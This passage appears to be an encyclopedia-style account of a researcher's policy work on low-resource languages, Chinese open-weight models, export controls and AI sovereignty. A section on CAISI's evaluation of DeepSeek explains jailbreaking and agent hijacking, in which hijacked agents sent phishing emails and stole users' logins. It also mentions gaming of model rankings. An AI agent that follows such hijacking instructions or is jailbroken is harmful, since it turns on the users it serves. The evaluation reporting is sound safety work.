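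The FDA response of October 2026 deals more broadly with medical devices that use generative AI. These devices are hard to test because they may answer the same question differently each time, and a conversation can go in directions the maker did not foresee. A good result in a fixed test before sale is therefore weaker evidence of safety for these devices than for, say, software that measures a tumour on a scan.

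### Languages with little digital text

Meinhardt was the second of nine authors on an April 2025 white paper about how developers build large language models for low-resource languages. These languages, which include most of the world's, have very little digital text for models to learn from.

A developer can include a small language in a model that covers a hundred or more. The model can then use some of what it has learned from larger languages, but the small language makes up a tiny part of its training data, and the results may reflect the habits of English speakers. A model for a single language or region can fit local usage better, but its developers often have less money and computing power, and they still have to find enough text.

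The white paper recommended more investment, research that involves the speakers and several academic disciplines, and fair ownership of the data. Ownership matters for much the same reason as in the privacy white paper. If developers take the few texts and recordings that exist, the speakers lose their say in how others use them. But strict control could leave developers with even less to train on.

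In February 2026 Meinhardt and four co-authors wrote about an earlier stage, making a language usable on computers. This can involve fonts, keyboards and software that turns printed pages into searchable text. They examined how AI tools could help and recommended ways to use them responsibly. Such tools could produce the text that language models lack, but they too learn from existing examples, so they tend to make the most mistakes in the languages that need them most. Speakers would have to check the results before anyone used them to train a new model, or the model would learn the errors.

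## Chinese open-weight models and AI sovereignty

In December 2025, Meinhardt returned to Chinese open source, the subject of her 2021 primer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief that cites the primer, examines who makes China's open-weight models, how good they are, and what their spread means for other countries. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, but seldom the training data, so most of these models are not strictly open source.

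The start-up DeepSeek made Chinese open-weight models famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. The news caused Nvidia, a chip designer, to lose more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history. Meinhardt and her co-authors thought the attention paid to DeepSeek obscured a much larger field of such models.

### Four families of models

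The comparison covers four model families hand-picked to show different kinds of developers and designs, so it is a sample of the field and not a ranking. Model sizes are given as the number of parameters, or weights.

| Family | Developer | Size of language models | Main strength | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba's cloud company | Eight models, 0.6 to 235 billion | 119 languages, images and sound | Apache 2.0 |
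| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, a start-up funded by a hedge fund | 671 billion, plus small versions from 1.5 billion | Mathematics and reasoning | MIT |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, a start-up | 1 trillion | Coding and using software tools | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, a start-up from Tsinghua University | 106 and 355 billion | Good all-round results | MIT |

More than a dozen Chinese organisations, including university laboratories and large companies such as Tencent and Baidu, were releasing powerful open models. Their resources differed widely. Alibaba has its own data centres and can maintain models of many sizes, while DeepSeek and Moonshot each concentrate on one flagship model. It was unclear how any of them would make money from models they give away. Alibaba hopes that users will pay for its cloud services, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public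 bodies.

To assess performance, Meinhardt and colleagues relied partly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. On 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model. Many of the 22 were versions of the same few models, so the count makes the lead look broader than it was. The top Chinese model, GLM-4.6, scored 74 points more than gpt-oss-120b, which on this kind of scale means voters would prefer its answer about 60% of the time.

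The authors warned that developers can game such rankings and often report their own test results. For example, by DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, later found it closer to one released eight months earlier, using some tests that are not public (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, May 2026).

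Other estimates from 2026 are lower. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September. Two months later Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, put it at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). But both compared open models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones.

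The brief's third finding concerned efficiency. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture-of-experts, in which parts of the model consist of many small networks, the "experts". For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model uses only a few experts. Qwen3's flagship has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion, or 9%, for any one token. This saves computation, which matters to companies that US export controls cut off from the best chips. It saves much less memory, because the computer must keep all the experts loaded, so the largest models still need expensive machines.

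Licences had also become more generous. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added one condition, that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, released some of its models openly in June 2025.

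### What the download figures show

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. In spring 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported a Chinese share of 41% over the past year. That is probably a share of only the downloads of models with a known home country. About half of all downloads are of models with no clear home country, so a 41% share of all downloads would leave less than a tenth for the US and everyone else. If so, comparing the 41% with the 17.1% would exaggerate the growth.

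According to the brief, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese base models. A derivative is a model that someone makes by modifying or further training an existing one, the base model. A Brazilian company's adaptation of Qwen counts toward the Chinese share, so the figure doesn't show who the developers are.

This use of Chinese base models has grown since. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives in March, and 凤凰网 reported more than 170,000 by the end of November. Of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025. The state-run Global Times published these figures (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*), but they come from a Korean think tank.

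Meinhardt and colleagues cautioned that none of this measures real use. Anyone can run an open model on their own machines, so nobody has a full count. A company may serve a million customers with a model it downloaded once, or never use the models it downloads. In later data from Hugging Face, among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from download totals about the flagship models in the table above.

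The authors wanted researchers to find out who uses which models, for what, and on whose hardware. They had some examples of adoption, such as Singapore's national AI programme, which chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. Such examples show that the models are in serious use, but not how common such use is.

### Risks for the users

A free model that is good enough appeals most to countries that cannot afford to build their own. It can also make them less reliant on American companies, which mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers. But Meinhardt and colleagues pointed out that users may come to depend on a Chinese company in other ways. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models in South Africa as part of its cloud services. Because the weights are public, a customer there could run the model elsewhere, but it would have to move its data and rebuild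 anything connected to Huawei's systems.

Data security likewise depends mainly on where a model runs. People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to DeepSeek, possibly to servers in China, where the government could obtain it. Running the model on their own computers removes most of that risk. The authors knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

Censorship is harder to avoid in this way, because Chinese content rules affect how developers train a model. Investigators had found the restrictions fairly easy to remove, and many businesses did not mind them. The paper still argued that Chinese state preferences could reach users abroad, presumably because many people will use a model without modifying it.

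The brief misreports a safety finding by CAISI. It states that CAISI found DeepSeek's models, on average, 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking (phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safety rules) than comparable American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) gives that figure for agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions that divert it from its user's task. The figure also applies only to agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

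CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. That ratio is also almost 12 to 1, so the number in the brief is about right, possibly by coincidence. However, the ratio is for R1-0528 alone, not an average across DeepSeek's models.

Mixing up the two attacks matters for anyone deciding whether to adopt such a model. Jailbreaking lets users misuse a model, and someone who has the weights can often train the safeguards away anyway. Hijacking harms innocent users. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole their users' login details. A ministry planning to let an agent handle its email should worry more about hijacking, which the brief does not mention. CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered ability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has since fixed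 the weakness.

The authors concluded that Western governments and researchers should work with Chinese laboratories, academics and officials on selected topics. They suggested joint academic research on safeguards, as well as discussions of incident reporting and risk management, which need not give away sensitive technical knowledge. They reasoned that unsafe Chinese models will be used, and misused, far outside China. This argument holds even for people who see China as a rival, though it assumes that Chinese developers would act on what they learned. The two governments have since taken a step in this direction. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

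### Beijing's policy

Meinhardt and colleagues gave the Chinese government some of the credit for open models because it had encouraged open-source AI since at least 2017, funded research and educated the engineers. But DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and China's premier invited its founder to a symposium only after the company had become known.

Others see open release as more deliberate. Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described it as a strategy in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Cheung and Wang (2026) also called it a calculated strategy in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. China is short of computing power, so it gains when developers abroad improve its models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their chips to any model whose weights are public.

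Yet some of their evidence fits the brief's account better. A manager at Z.ai told an interviewer that the company opened its flagship model after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek, and because Americans would not trust a service run from China. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its best models. These companies would have had less choice if openness were simply state policy.

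The brief also warned that government support might not last. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in July 2026 officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. That same month, President Xi Jinping publicly called for both open source and tighter control of risks. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who co-wrote the brief, took this to mean that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Webster thought cyberattacks on China were more likely to trigger a crackdown than dissidents using open models.

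On 16 October, two ministries then proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies may still offer their models abroad through apps and websites. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), technology already public through open source would be exempt.

The exemption protects models already released but may not protect future ones. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the draft sets thresholds for large models, including 2 trillion parameters and 10^26 training operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's order. The largest Chinese open model of early 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, so a successor of that size would exceed the parameter threshold.

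DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and received permission to release models openly, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and exporters of certain technologies have had to register since October while they wait for the final rules. Beijing still permits open releases for now, but it is creating a legal way to stop particular ones.

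### What countries mean by AI sovereignty

Countries that rely on American AI face similar uncertainty. For example, US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Such cases have made AI sovereignty a popular goal. In *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma*, published by Stanford HAI in February 2026, Pava, Meinhardt and two colleagues explained why the term has no agreed definition.

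The term comes from older arguments about control of the internet and data, which never settled on a definition. Governments use it to mean national independence, while companies often mean control over their own systems. Its meaning also depends on the layer of technology. A country might call its computing sovereign because the data centre is on its territory, because a local company owns it, or because the chips are domestic, and few countries could meet the last test. Governments also want sovereignty for different reasons, which can conflict. A law that keeps data in the country makes regulation easier but can hinder research with partners abroad.

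The authors distinguished a "harder" notion of sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some influence over its suppliers. They thought most countries could not afford the first and warned that the second can give a false sense of security. They advised countries to decide why they want less dependence, and at which layer, before spending money. They called the aim "strategic interdependence", which is close to the "safe interdependence" that Meinhardt recommended to Europe in 2020.

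### Sovereignty as a product

Five months later, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies sell as AI sovereignty. It used public information and counted only products and partnerships that large companies explicitly market as sovereign.

| Seller | What it sells | What the customer gains | What the customer still depends on |
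|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries | Computing at home, often run by a local telecoms company | Nvidia's chips and software |
| Microsoft and Google | Clouds that local partners operate, among other options | Local staff and more protection from foreign law | The American company's cloud technology |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | A separate European cloud | Data and staff inside the EU | Amazon, which owns it |
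| OpenAI | ChatGPT adapted to a country, sometimes with data centres | Local data storage and services in local languages | Models it cannot inspect or modify |
| Smaller companies | Local models, clouds and chips | Better fit with local languages and laws | Mostly foreign chips, and often foreign models |

Customers of the French cloud service Bleu still depend on American technology, but they exchange a legal risk for a smaller supply risk. French telecoms and IT companies own and operate Bleu using Microsoft's Azure technology. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Such a demand to Microsoft should yield no data from Bleu, because a French company controls access to its systems. But Bleu needs Microsoft's software and, over time, its updates. If the US government banned Microsoft from supplying France, Bleu's data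 would remain safe from American courts, but its service would gradually become outdated.

This is why the authors advise governments to calibrate interdependence rather than try to end it. In their view, a country should build its own capacity where a failure would be critical, buy abroad where that is efficient, and keep the ability to switch. They recommend open models as one way to do this, but warn that these still need chips and data centres.

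The advice is sensible, but it gives officials no way to tell how much dependence is too much. By comparison, the European Commission treats reliance on a single outside country for 60% of supply as a warning sign in supply chains. The survey also leaves out Chinese sellers such as Huawei and Alibaba, although it describes the lack of a large alternative to American companies as the main unsolved problem. It states that local developers mostly adapt American open models, but the South Korean figures contradict this for at least that country.

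Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author is a consultant to Google, according to the survey's disclosures. The advice to accept some reliance on American suppliers suits all four companies. But the authors also describe how these companies' products can lock customers in, which a sponsor would not want to read, and they say that no funder influenced the work.

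Some Chinese legal scholars want more domestic control. They argue, in Cheung and Wang's summary, that a foreign closed model sends data abroad, cannot be overseen and may be cut off at any time. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems but leaves users dependent on its owner. A government or army can run a model offline and test it on secret data only if it has the weights. This argument is convincing for military use, and Meinhardt and her co-authors also accept domestic capacity where it is critical. Requiring domestic control for every use would be very expensive. China has gone further than most countries in building its own chips, yet DeepSeek's founder told investors that it has only 5% of America's computing power and needs four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

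Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is closer to the Stanford position and also favours open models. Its examples include a Māori broadcaster's speech tools, built under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Mozilla puts more weight than Stanford on ownership and less on choosing between suppliers. Its strongest example is Switzerland, where a public consortium released a national model with its weights, data and training code. Nobody can take that model away from the Swiss, but they trained it on Nvidia chips and will need more chips to train the next one.
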